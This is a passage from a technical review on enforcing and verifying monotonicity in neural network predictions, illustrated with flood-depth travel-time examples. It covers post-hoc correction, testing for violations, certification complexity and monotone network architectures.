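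Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations based on the heights of Indian children. With 500 children, enforcing monotonicity reduced the largest error in the estimated growth curve from 7.28 cm to 5.08 cm on average. With 37,623 children, the original curve was much more accurate, and the error fell only from 0.72 cm to 0.70 cm.

Correcting every violation in a neural network's forecasts can leave them barely more accurate. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) corrects share price forecasts that each give several percentiles. A lower percentile should never exceed a higher one. This is an ordering among outputs, but the same sorting methods apply. For BMW shares, 82.41% of the test samples broke this ordering before correction and none did afterwards. The average percentile forecast loss stayed at 0.39 to two decimal places, and the mean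 absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.95.

*Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) found that sorting brought limited improvement to traditional percentile models and concluded that correction can help only if the model is not misspecified. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem, since Chen and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds even when the model is misspecified. The weak results are better read as evidence that the gain is often small, because sorting can undo a wrong order, but a model that omits something important usually has other errors that sorting does not fix.

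The guarantee also covers only distance from the true curve, and sorting can make the forecasts' coverage wrong. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs an example with two forecasts of a changing quantity, which should be at or above the outcome 50% and 75% of the time. Over a repeating sequence of eight steps, they are, although at one step the 50% forecast is higher than the 75% forecast. Sorting them changes the frequencies to 37.5% and 87.5%.

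### Several inputs at once

Predicted travel times may have to satisfy rules about both traffic and water depth. In this invented table of predicted minutes, neither deeper water nor heavier traffic should shorten the trip.

| | 100 mm | 200 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4 | 1 |
| Heavy traffic | 2 | 3 |

The rules do not compare light traffic at 200 mm with heavy traffic at 100 mm, since one case has more water and the other more traffic. They do require the other three values to be at least as large as the 4, but all three are smaller. Lowering the 4 to 1 would remove all three violations, so the table proves only one error. The largest fall is 3 minutes, from 4 to 1, so at least one of those two predictions is wrong by at least 1.5 minutes.

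*Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) gives a general way to count that replaces the subsequence bound when some inputs have no required order. The method collects violating pairs, using each prediction at most once as the one that should be lower and at most once as the one that should be higher. The size of the largest such collection is the smallest number of predictions that must change to remove every violation, and at least that many are wrong. In the table, the 4 is the prediction that should be lower in every violating pair, so the collection can hold only one pair.

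The result of sorting depends on which variable the software sorts by first. Sorting by depth and then by traffic gives 1, 3 in the light-traffic row and 2, 4 in the heavy-traffic row, while sorting by traffic first gives 1, 2 and 3, 4. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that each result is at least as close as the original to the true values, provided those values obey both rules. They suggest averaging the two results, which gives 1, 2.5 and 2.5, 4.

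Isotonic regression has a single answer, which here is 2.33 in three cells and 3 in the last. Westling, van der Laan and Carone (2018), in *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression*, prove that the largest error of the corrected predictions over such a grid is never greater than that of the originals. The computation gets harder with more inputs, and a grid with ten values for each of five inputs already requires 100,000 predictions. They name ready-made software for one and two inputs, but for three or more they knew of no purpose-built algorithm and recommended general optimization software.

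The corrected prediction for an input depends on the choice of grid. A sweep at 0, 200 and 300 mm gives 1.0, 1.9 and 6.0, which needs no correction. Adding 100 mm, where the prediction is 2.3, reveals the violation, and the running maximum then raises the answer at 200 mm from 1.9 to 2.3. Unless the software always uses the same grid, the same road at the same depth can get different travel times. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman et al., 2020) describes an envelope method that avoids a fixed grid by searching for conflicting inputs each time it makes a prediction.

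### Correcting with a false rule

All these guarantees require the rule to be true. If a network perfectly predicted trip times on the invented roads where flooding a shortcut relieved congestion, imposing the rule that deeper water never shortens the trip would make some of its predictions wrong.

| Depth on the shortcut | 0 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm | 300 mm (closed) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
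| True and predicted minutes | 83 | 84 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| Running maximum | 83 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 19 |
| Isotonic regression | 75.25 | 75.25 | 75.25 | 75.25 | 10.25 |
| Rearrangement | 65 | 69 | 83 | 84 | 19 |

Every method makes a perfect forecast worse. Isotonic regression removes any effect of flooding, and rearrangement reverses the pattern, so the dry day has the shortest predicted trip.

The damage has a limit. Yang and Barber show that if the true curve never falls by more than some amount ε, isotonic regression moves it by at most ε at any point. Because the method also never increases the largest distance between two curves, the correction can add at most ε to the largest error. That limit is small for a rule with small exceptions, but here ε is 19 minutes. More data do not help if the rule is false. *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) shows that as the sample grows, isotonic regression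 approaches the non-decreasing curve closest to the truth, even if the true curve sometimes falls.

The g/2 bound needs a similar allowance. If the true value might fall by as much as δ between two depths, a predicted fall of g proves an error of at least (g − δ)/2. With δ at 0.1, the fall from 2.3 to 1.9 proves an error of at least 0.15, but with δ at 0.4 or more, it doesn't prove any error.

### Logging violations before correction

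Correction also removes evidence of how wrong the predictions were. Isotonic regression turns 1.0, 2.3, 1.9, 6.0 into 1.0, 2.1, 2.1, 6.0, but it produces the same output from 1.0, 3.2, 1.0, 6.0, so a user who sees only the corrected values can't tell which sequence the network predicted. The fall of 0.4 in the first sequence proves that a prediction is wrong by at least 0.2, while the fall of 2.2 in the second proves an error of at least 1.1.

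In *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series*, whose applications include river flow, De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026) fit each percentile separately and then rearrange the results. They point out that rearranging makes the displayed curve monotone without modelling the percentiles jointly. A violation rate of zero after rearranging is therefore a result of the correction and doesn't show whether the model's own predictions were monotone.

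A simple remedy is to run the check before correcting the predictions and to store the originals with the corrected ones. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) reports the proportion of predicted percentiles that sorting has to change. This proportion is useful to track alongside a measure of size, because a fall of 0.01 and a fall of 2.2 can change the same number of predictions. If the largest fall in each sweep is recorded, the operator can halve it to get the minimum error. Storing the road and the two depths shows where to look for the cause.

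## How a trained network is searched for violations

The bounds and corrections above start from violations already found. The easiest way to look for violations is to run the network on a single road at increasing depths, which requires no access to the network's internals.

The step between depths determines which violations a sweep can find. Suppose a network predicts an inflation of 2.3 at 100 mm, 2.4 at 120 mm, 1.8 at 140 mm and 2.6 at 200 mm. A sweep in steps of 100 mm returns only 2.3 and 2.6 and misses the fall from 2.4 to 1.8, which a sweep in steps of 20 mm would find. If the steps are very small, the tester should compare each prediction with the highest earlier one, not just with the one before it. In steps of 1 mm, the same fall of 0.6 becomes twenty falls of about 0.03, and a test that compares only adjacent predictions and ignores changes below 0.05 would miss them all.

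Even a fine sweep leaves gaps between the tested depths. If the prediction never falls faster than K per millimetre, a clean sweep with step h rules out any fall of 2Kh or more. The prediction can drop by less than Kh before the first tested depth within a hidden fall and by less than Kh after the last, and the sweep has shown no drop from the first to the last. But K is hard to obtain. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast its output can change in any direction, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

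A derivative test doesn't require choosing a step size. Automatic differentiation, which training software already uses, gives the slope of the prediction with respect to depth at any point, and a negative slope is a violation. The test requires access to the network's weights, as well as a tolerance, because rounding can turn a slope of zero into a tiny negative number. Alif and Afrin count a slope only if it has the wrong sign by more than 0.0001, measured per standard deviation of the input. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 cut the violation rate of unconstrained networks on a credit-rating task from about 7% to 0.4%, so most of those violations were very shallow.

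Another version of the test used a finite step of 5% of the input's range, which would be 15 mm for depths from 0 to 300 mm. It ranked the networks almost exactly as the slope test did. The two tests can still disagree at a single point. If the prediction dips for 3 mm and then recovers, the slope is negative in the dip, but a 15 mm step may show a rise.

Sweeps from one starting point can miss violations when the rule covers several inputs. Suppose a network predicts a 2-minute trip for light traffic and 100 mm of water. It predicts 3 minutes if only the water rises to 200 mm, 3 minutes if only the traffic gets heavier, and 1 minute if both happen. Both sweeps from the first case show longer trips, yet the predicted trip gets shorter when both conditions worsen. A sweep that started at 200 mm and increased the traffic would catch the fault, so a tester needs many starting points. *Certified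 Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar fault in a network that predicts whether an arrested person will reoffend. For one person, the predicted risk rose with each of four criminal-record counts when they were plotted separately, but reducing those counts together also raised it.

### Why random pairs of records mislead

Because real records rarely differ only in depth, a tester might compare random pairs of them and count how often the deeper flood has the shorter predicted time. In the earlier example f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, this count approaches one half even though the function always rises with x₁. Alif and Afrin's proof is short. Take two records, call the one with the larger x₁ the first, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first record's values minus the second's. The pair counts as a violation when a·Δ₁ + b·Δ₂ < 0, which is the same as

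Δ₂ < −(a/b) × Δ₁.

As b grows relative to a, the right-hand side approaches zero. Because x₂ is independent of x₁, Δ₂ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the share of "violations" approaches 50%. If both inputs follow the same bell curve, the share is arctan(b/a)/π, which is 25% when a and b are equal and 47% when b is ten times a.

A network can also score well on this measure and still break the rule. When Alif and Afrin trained networks to reduce random-pair violations, the networks with the lowest counts, 6% to 15% of pairs, broke the actual rule on nearly the whole input range. On a task of predicting income from census records, a network that was monotone by construction had violations in 29% of pairs, the same as an unconstrained one. Alif and Afrin know of no published work that relies on the measure, but they include it because it is easy to adopt by accident. The remedy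 is to copy a real record, change only the depth in the copy, and compare the two predictions.

### The choice of test inputs

A violation rate also depends on where the test inputs come from. On the census task, Alif and Afrin's unconstrained networks broke a rule at 5% of real test records, but at 26% of points drawn evenly from the full range of every numerical input. Because the full range extends to the largest capital gain in the training data, much of it is far from any real person's record. The rate was 15% when they excluded the top and bottom 1% of each input's values. The choice of inputs made little difference on a heart-disease task, where the rates were 49%, 50% and 44%.

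Real records contain mostly shallow water, so a flood network tested only on them goes largely unchecked in deep water. Drawing every input evenly from its full range produces combinations that no city has, such as an alley with six lanes. Trimming the ranges could remove the deepest floods, where an operator most needs the prediction. A reasonable compromise is to take the roads and traffic from real records and draw the depth evenly from its full passable range. A violation rate means little unless the tester also reports how the inputs were chosen.

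### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester checks N random points and finds no violation. If the rule fails at a share p of all points, each sample misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and all N miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for p gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N.

If n random samples contain no violations, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the true share of violations is at most ln(1/δ)/n, because with a larger share, the probability of finding none would have been below δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so 2,000 samples without a violation give a limit of 0.15%. A limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 such samples. If one of 2,000 samples is a violation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning, gives a limit of 0.24%.

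The tester must draw the samples independently and not have used them to train or select the network. The confidence level applies to each network separately. Someone who tests 40 networks and wants 95% confidence in all 40 limits at once can divide δ by 40, which raises each limit from 0.15% to 0.33% if each network has 2,000 clean samples.

The bound limits how common violations are under the chosen sampling, but not how large they are or where they occur. In the simulated storm that left 48,844 road links wet, a violation rate of 0.15% would mean about 73 links. If one of them were on a main route, a planner might query it many times a day.

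Alif and Afrin's best penalty method kept the share of inputs violating a rule below 0.2% for each network, at 95% confidence. A targeted search still found violations of 63% of the rules they tested on these networks. The slopes at those points had the wrong sign and magnitudes of 0.10 to 0.19, at least a thousand times the tolerance.

### Searching where violations are likely

A directed search uses its early results to decide where to look next. Alif and Afrin use one to supply counterexamples during training. For each rule, it draws 20,000 random points, keeps the 32 with the worst slopes, and moves each at random in shrinking steps to look for a worse slope. It then checks the slopes at the final points, so every violation it reports is real.

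A tester without access to the network's weights can search for violations using an approximate model whose workings are open to inspection. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, build such a model, use verification software to calculate which inputs should violate monotonicity on it, and then test the original model on those inputs. In trials on 90 models, this could outperform adaptive random testing in both effectiveness and efficiency. Any violation that the original repeats is genuine, but finding none doesn't show that the original is monotonic, because the approximation may be wrong for the inputs where the original violates monotonicity.

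### Proving that no violation exists

Certification is a proof that a trained network obeys the rule everywhere in a stated region of inputs. The usual methods apply to networks built from ReLUs, which are units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear formula. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can therefore describe it exactly. For a ReLU with input s and output y, the program adds a switch z, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

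y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ u·z,  y ≤ s − l·(1 − z),

where l and u are lower and upper limits on s, with l below zero and u above it. If z is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal s. If z is 0, the first and third force y to be zero, and the second allows this only when s is not positive.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, use this to compare two copies of the same network. The copies share every input except one, which is higher in the second copy by some amount ε between 0 and δ. For flood depth, the program would find the minimum of

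D = f(x with depth d + ε) − f(x with depth d)

over all permitted x, d and ε. If the minimum is zero, the network obeys the rule throughout the region. If it is negative, the solver returns the two inputs that cause the fall. The shared inputs keep all else equal, as the rule requires.

Their own networks predict blood glucose an hour ahead from seven recent glucose readings and seven insulin doses. More insulin should never raise the prediction, so the program searches for the maximum of D instead of the minimum. They raised one dose at a time by up to 0.1 units. Such small steps are enough if the permitted doses form an unbroken range, because any larger increase can be divided into small ones. Glucose could range from 40 to 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The tested dose could be up to 5 units and the others up to 0.1.

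Two of the three networks failed. One counterexample had a glucose pattern that patients rarely show, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the analysis with the glucose inputs fixed to each of 10,800 recorded histories. The worst responses were nearly the same. Someone testing a flood model could likewise fix the road and traffic inputs to real records and let the solver choose the depths. If the solver found no violations, that result would hold for every permitted depth on those roads under the recorded traffic, but not for other roads or traffic.

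Liu and colleagues, also in 2020, certified networks by minimising the slope, which requires only one copy of the network. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU adds a fixed amount to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off. Suppose three ReLUs contribute +3, −2 and +1. The slope is negative only if an input turns on the second ReLU and leaves the first off. The solver checks whether any permitted input does this.

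This can certify networks as monotone when simply inspecting the weights cannot. A network is clearly monotone if the weights along each path from the depth input to the output have a non-negative product. But one network that Liu and colleagues certified had 100,000 such paths, and the product was negative on 42,972 of them.

For deeper networks, they split the network into two-layer blocks and certify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network, but a monotone network can still fail this test. For example, two blocks that each reverse the order of their inputs preserve it when combined. They therefore train every block to be monotone so that the network passes.

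*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that visits every region in which the network is linear and checks the sign of the slope there. This shows whether the network violates monotonicity and, if so, in which part of the input range.

### How large a network can be

A method that can quickly certify every large network is unlikely to exist. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, used two copies of the network in parallel to prove that checking monotonicity rules on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if a suitable counterexample lets us quickly confirm a "no" answer. It is co-NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

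Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives another proof with an explicit construction. It starts from a logical formula and builds a network g(z) that is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution and positive somewhere if it has one. An extra input t, between 0 and 1, then enters as

f(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

As t rises, f stays at zero where g is zero and falls from a positive value where g is positive. Certifying that f never falls as t rises therefore means proving that the formula has no solution, which is a standard hard problem.

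For networks with sigmoidal units, which respond along a smooth S-shaped curve, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. That problem is probably harder than anything in co-NP. Wurm says this is why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or can't guarantee an answer.

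These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. The difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. According to Froese and colleagues, a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that is about 17 million regions with two inputs and about 10¹⁸ with five. They also show that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no method for the general verification problem can in the worst case do much better than visiting every region.

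When depth is the only free input, the same formula gives only about 4,096 regions. Instead of sweeping one road, software can therefore check every linear piece exactly, which leaves no gaps between depths. Certifying all roads and conditions at once is the difficult part.

Liu and colleagues certified networks with 100 neurons in one hidden layer in under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches. A solver can sometimes stop early, because a non-negative lower bound on the slope is enough to prove monotonicity.

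Alif and Afrin first tried a mixed-integer program on an ordinary workstation. In preliminary runs, it did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 switches. Their networks had two hidden layers, so the slope involves products of switches. They then tried branch-and-bound, which divides the input range into smaller and smaller boxes until it can determine the sign of the slope in each. With 30 seconds per rule, it proved monotonicity on an average of 25% of the range for networks trained with their two strongest penalty methods. They could certify only networks that were monotone by construction, though they note that longer runs or tighter bounds might change this.

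General verification tools are becoming easier to apply to this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a new version of the competition's specification language can describe several copies of one network, which the older version could not. The winning tool calculates limits on each layer's output from those of the previous layer, then splits the problem wherever the limits are too loose.

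Rounding remains a problem for all these tools. Past competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026, a counterexample whose output missed a condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

A monotonicity check always reaches this boundary because the two-copy program allows ε to be zero, which makes D zero. The solver then has to distinguish a minimum of exactly zero from one slightly below it. A tester can avoid this by certifying a slightly weaker rule, for example that predicted inflation never falls by more than 0.001.

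Other physical plausibility constraints can be easier to certify if the architecture suits them. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference of two monotone ones. Evaluating both parts at the lowest and highest corners of an input range gives guaranteed limits on the output. These limits could certify that predicted inflation never drops below 1.0, but not that it rises with depth, since the difference of two rising functions can fall.

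### Choosing a method

One confirmed violation is enough to show that a network breaks the rule, so it makes sense to start with searches that take little compute and attempt certification only if they find nothing.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a clean result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of one input | Predictions only | One query per depth | No fall among the tested depths, for that road and those conditions |
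| Derivative test | Weights | One slope calculation per point and rule | No wrong-signed slope beyond the tolerance at the tested points |
| Random sampling with a bound | Predictions or weights, depending on the test | About 30,000 samples for a 0.01% limit at 95% confidence | Violations are rare under the chosen sampling |
| Directed search | Weights, or predictions plus a stand-in model | Thousands of slope calculations, or building and analysing the stand-in | Nothing beyond the points tested |
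| Exact check of one road | Weights | Thousands of linear pieces for a small network | The rule holds at every depth, with the other inputs fixed |
| Certification over all inputs | Weights | Seconds for some small networks, impractical for many larger ones | The rule holds everywhere in the stated region, up to rounding |

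## How monotonicity is built into training

The mildest form of constrained training keeps an ordinary network but adds a cost for breaking the rule.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, calculated this penalty on artificial pairs of inputs. They drew an input vector from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training data, then moved one input that had a rule by a random amount in the direction that should raise the prediction, keeping the other inputs fixed. The penalty was zero if the prediction rose or stayed level, and the square of the drop if it fell, so a drop from 2.3 to 1.9 would give a penalty of 0.16. Training then minimised the prediction error plus λ times the average penalty. They justified this sum with a Bayesian argument, in which functions become exponentially less plausible as their average penalty grows, and λ expresses how strongly the modeller believes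 the rule.

They tried the method on credit applications and on blood tests that indicate how much a patient drinks, with 500 pairs per input and a λ of 5,000, chosen simply because it was large. On new pairs, the average penalty was about 0.00002 for credit and 0.000002 for the blood tests, compared with 0.005 for ordinary training in both cases, so the violations had nearly disappeared. They did not know the directions of the rules in advance, so they took them from the signs of the weights in a linear model of the training data, and the rules could be wrong if that model was.

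Later penalties use slopes instead of pairs. For an input x with a rule, training adds

λ · mean(max(0, −s · ∂f/∂x)²),

where s is the rule's sign, +1 or −1. For flood depth it is +1, so a positive slope costs nothing and a slope of −0.1 costs 0.01. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) introduced a point-wise penalty that requires no change to the architecture.

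A squared penalty can leave small violations in place because it fades quickly as the slope approaches zero. Suppose noise in the data favours a slope of −0.1, and any other slope m adds (m + 0.1)² to the prediction error. With a squared penalty λm², the best slope is −0.1/(1 + λ), which is still negative however large λ is. With an unsquared penalty like the one Afolayan and colleagues use for trip times, the best slope is exactly zero once λ reaches 0.2. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) make the same point about hints in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*: guaranteeing monotonicity even on the sampled pairs would require an unsquared penalty with a large enough weight.

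Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, object that such penalties have no reference for what counts as a violation. They fit a straight line to the network's predictions for a batch of records, sort the records by prediction, and penalise each step that rises less than the line. This can penalise a correct curve. If the predictions at 0, 100 and 200 mm are 1.0, 2.1 and 7.0, the fitted line rises by 3.0 per 100 mm, so the first step is penalised by (3.0 − 1.1)² even though the curve never falls. As written, the formula also gives no penalty if the predictions fall with depth in a straight line, because the fitted line then slopes downwards too. Neighbouring records also differ in more than depth, so the method has the same weakness as comparing random pairs. The monotonicity rule already supplies a reference, a slope of zero with all else equal.

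### Where a penalty takes effect

A slope penalty depends only on the slopes at the points where training evaluates it. If those points are at 50, 100 and 150 mm of water, a dip in the prediction at 125 mm can go unpenalized. Trained networks usually bend gradually, so a penalty at one depth also influences nearby depths. But if every training record has less than 150 mm of water, little prevents the prediction from falling at 250 mm.

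The penalty needs no measured travel times, so training can also evaluate it at invented points. Alif and Afrin added points drawn from the full range of inputs, which left fewer violations across that range in all 30 of their comparisons. They also show that if the average squared penalty over some distribution of points is R, then at most a fraction R/τ² of those points have a wrong-signed slope steeper than τ. For R = 0.0001, this bound is 1% when τ = 0.1 but 100% when τ = 0.01, so it doesn't limit how common shallow violations are.

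Moving to a different distribution weakens the bound further. If the new distribution is at most r times as dense as the old one everywhere, the share of violations can grow by a factor of at most r. No such r exists if the new distribution includes deep water and the old one did not.

### Non-negative weights

A network that is monotone by construction needs no penalty points. The simplest design restricts the signs of the weights. Here is a network with two units, where σ is the activation function that each unit applies:

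f(d) = c + v₁·σ(w₁d + b₁) + v₂·σ(w₂d + b₂).

The output v₁σ(w₁d + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂d + b₂) + c cannot fall as d increases if σ never falls as its input rises and w₁, w₂, v₁ and v₂ are all zero or more. When d increases, w₁d + b₁ cannot fall, so neither can σ(w₁d + b₁) or v₁ times that value. The same holds for the second unit, and therefore for the sum. The constants b₁, b₂ and c can take any value because they do not affect the direction of change.

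With ReLU units, for example, the network

f(d) = 1 + 0.011·ReLU(d) + 0.038·ReLU(d − 100)

gives 1.0, 2.1 and 7.0 at 0, 100 and 200 mm, the same as the quadratic speed curve. If training could change 0.038 to −0.015, the prediction at 200 mm would be 1.7, which breaks the rule.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) extends the argument to any number of layers by induction. If no output of one layer falls, no output of the next can fall either. The training algorithm does not have to check the signs of the weights, because it can adjust an unrestricted number z while the network uses z² as the weight, as in that paper, or |z| or eᶻ. The exponential is never zero, so a network that uses it can approach a flat response but not reach one.

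Most networks must be monotonic in only some of their inputs. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) make the first-layer weights non-negative for inputs that may only raise the prediction, non-positive for inputs that may only lower it, and unrestricted for the rest. All later weights are non-negative. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026), which models damage in materials, instead splits each hidden layer into three streams: one with exponentiated weights for the monotonic input, an unrestricted one for the other input, and one that joins them.

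Because the guarantee holds for all permitted weights, changing the weights within those limits doesn't break it. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) cites a lake model whose architecture makes predicted density rise with depth. The predictions still followed this rule when the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off units, to estimate uncertainty, but training penalties did not ensure this.

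Averaging the weights of two networks that never fall can produce one that does. Alif and Afrin give the example of ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(2 − x). Averaging their weights and constants gives −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which falls everywhere above x = −2. If both networks had used only non-negative weights, their average would have too, so it could not have fallen.

### Curves that level off

Sign restrictions on the weights limit a network made only of ReLUs to convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the input rises. Each ReLU has this property because its slope is zero at first and then positive, and adding ReLUs with non-negative weights, or feeding them into further ReLUs, preserves it. Such a network can't represent a prediction that rises with depth and then levels off.

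This may not matter for a single flooded road, where travel time rises more and more steeply with depth on the quadratic curve, but it matters for the fastest route. Suppose a road takes 1.0 minute when dry, 2.1 minutes under 100 mm of water and 7.0 minutes under 200 mm, and closes at 300 mm. A dry detour always takes 3 minutes. The fastest times at the four depths are then 1.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.0 minutes. A convex curve through 1.0 at 0 mm and 3.0 at 300 mm can be no higher than 2.33 at 200 mm. Even with the error spread over 0, 200 and 300 mm, a convex network is wrong by at least 20 seconds at one of those depths, however many units it has.

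Runje and Shankaranarayana demonstrate the problem with the curve x³, which flattens as x rises from −1 to 0 and steepens from 0 to 1. Increasing the number of sign-restricted ReLUs from 2 to 32 brought no significant improvement. Their remedy is to divide each layer among three kinds of unit. For ReLUs these are:

- a convex unit, max(x, 0), which is flat and then rises
- a concave unit, min(x, 0), which rises and then becomes flat
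- a saturating unit, which limits x to the range from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends.

None of the three ever falls, so the guarantee remains. In the example, if r is the travel time on the flooded road, one concave unit in a second layer gives the fastest time exactly:

3 + min(r − 3, 0).

With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function that obeys the monotonicity constraints. For one input, it can approximate the curve with a staircase that steps up by 0.1 each time the curve rises by another 0.1. The staircase stays within 0.1 of the curve, and a steep saturating unit can supply each step. For several inputs, the proof requires at most as many layers as there are inputs. The proof uses only saturating units, but in practice Runje and Shankaranarayana found that networks made mostly of the other two kinds were easier to train and more accurate.

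*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the requirement to four layers, regardless of the number of inputs. One version alternates an activation with its mirror image, such as max(x, 0) and min(x, 0). Another uses only ordinary ReLUs and makes all weights non-positive, so each layer reverses the direction of change and an even number of layers restores it. For example, 3 − 0.02·ReLU(100 − d) rises from 1 at d = 0 mm to 3 at d = 100 mm and then stays level.

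An older solution avoids these activations. Sill's *Monotonic Networks* divides rising linear functions into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum across groups. The maximum produces the parts of the curve that steepen, and the minimum produces the parts that flatten. For the fastest route, one group would contain 1 + 0.011d and 0.049d − 2.8, and the other would contain an almost flat line at 3. Sill proved that this design can approximate any smooth monotone function with bounded slopes, but Runje and Shankaranarayana describe such networks as very difficult to train. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a related design that passes each maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

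### Lattices, integrals and limited slopes

A lattice model is a table of predictions at regularly spaced inputs, with interpolation between them. Gupta and colleagues guarantee monotonicity by requiring each prediction in the table to be at least as large as the one at the next lower level of each input. A table with two traffic levels and two depths needs four such comparisons, which still allow every monotone function the table can represent. The drawback is size, because even with two levels per input, a table for D inputs needs 2ᴰ entries, or 65,536 for 16 inputs.

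*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) combines many small lattices with linear layers and calibrators, which are adjustable curves for single inputs. After each training step, the method sets any negative weight that should be non-negative to zero and applies isotonic regression to the calibrators. Here isotonic regression corrects the network's parameters instead of its predictions, so monotonicity also holds between the grid points. With suitable interpolation, a linear layer followed by two lattice layers can approximate any function that obeys the monotonicity rules. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies this design to forecasts of cumulative probability, which must never fall as the threshold rises.

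A third approach makes the slope positive and adds it up. Tan describes a design by Antoine Wehenkel and Gilles Louppe in which the network learns a strictly positive function and integrates it. For depth, this means

f(x, d) = a(x) + ∫₀ᵈ g(x, t) dt, with g always above zero.

The slope of f at depth d is g(x, d), which is positive, so f must rise with depth, but it can steepen or flatten. This form can approximate any smooth curve that rises with depth, and can come close to a flat stretch without reaching one. Both a and g can rise or fall with traffic, so making f monotonic in traffic as well needs a further restriction. A crude estimate of the integral, which multiplies d by the value of g at half that depth, can break the depth rule. If a is 1, g is 0.02 at 50 mm and g is 0.005 at 100 mm, the estimates of f are 3.0 at 100 mm and 2.0 at 200 mm, although the exact integral never falls.

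Lipschitz-limited networks start with a cap on how fast the prediction can change. If the slope of a network g with respect to depth always lies between −λ and λ, then

f(x, d) = g(x, d) + λd

has a slope between 0 and 2λ. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) enforces the cap by limiting the weights in each layer, and adds the linear term through a single connection that bypasses them. An earlier version of the capped network classifies particle decays in real time for the LHCb experiment at CERN. The choice of λ determines what the network can represent. Inflation on the quadratic curve climbs from 7 at 200 mm to 42 at 300 mm, an average of 0.35 per millimetre, so λ must be at least 0.175. With a smaller λ, no amount of training data would let the network follow that rise.

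### Training on counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* keeps an ordinary ReLU network and combines retraining with a guarantee at prediction time. For each training record, a solver varies only the features that have monotonicity rules. It searches for the highest prediction among versions of the record that should score lower than the original, and for the lowest among those that should score higher. This search takes a few seconds. On a dataset of car fuel economy, searching the whole input space for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes, and such a pair might look nothing like real data.

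Counterexamples have no measured target values, but the next round of training needs them. For numerical predictions, the method averages the network's predictions at the training point and its counterexamples, and assigns this average to all of them. If the network predicts 2.3 for a record at 100 mm and the solver finds a counterexample at 200 mm where it predicts 1.9, both points get the target 2.1. This removes the conflict, but the target comes only from the network's own predictions and adds no evidence about the road. If true inflation at 200 mm is 7.0, retraining reinforces a large error there. Alif and Afrin avoid invented targets by adding their counterexamples, with slightly altered copies, to the points where the slope penalty applies.

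Retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by an average of 62%, so something else has to provide the guarantee. That is the job of the monotone envelope. The upper envelope is the running maximum from the section on corrections, with a solver covering every depth instead of a grid:

fᵘ(x, d) = maximum of f(x, d′) over all d′ ≤ d.

The lower envelope takes the lowest prediction at that depth or any deeper one. The method uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

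When several inputs have rules, the search must vary them together. Take the earlier table of predicted minutes:

| | 100 mm | 200 mm |
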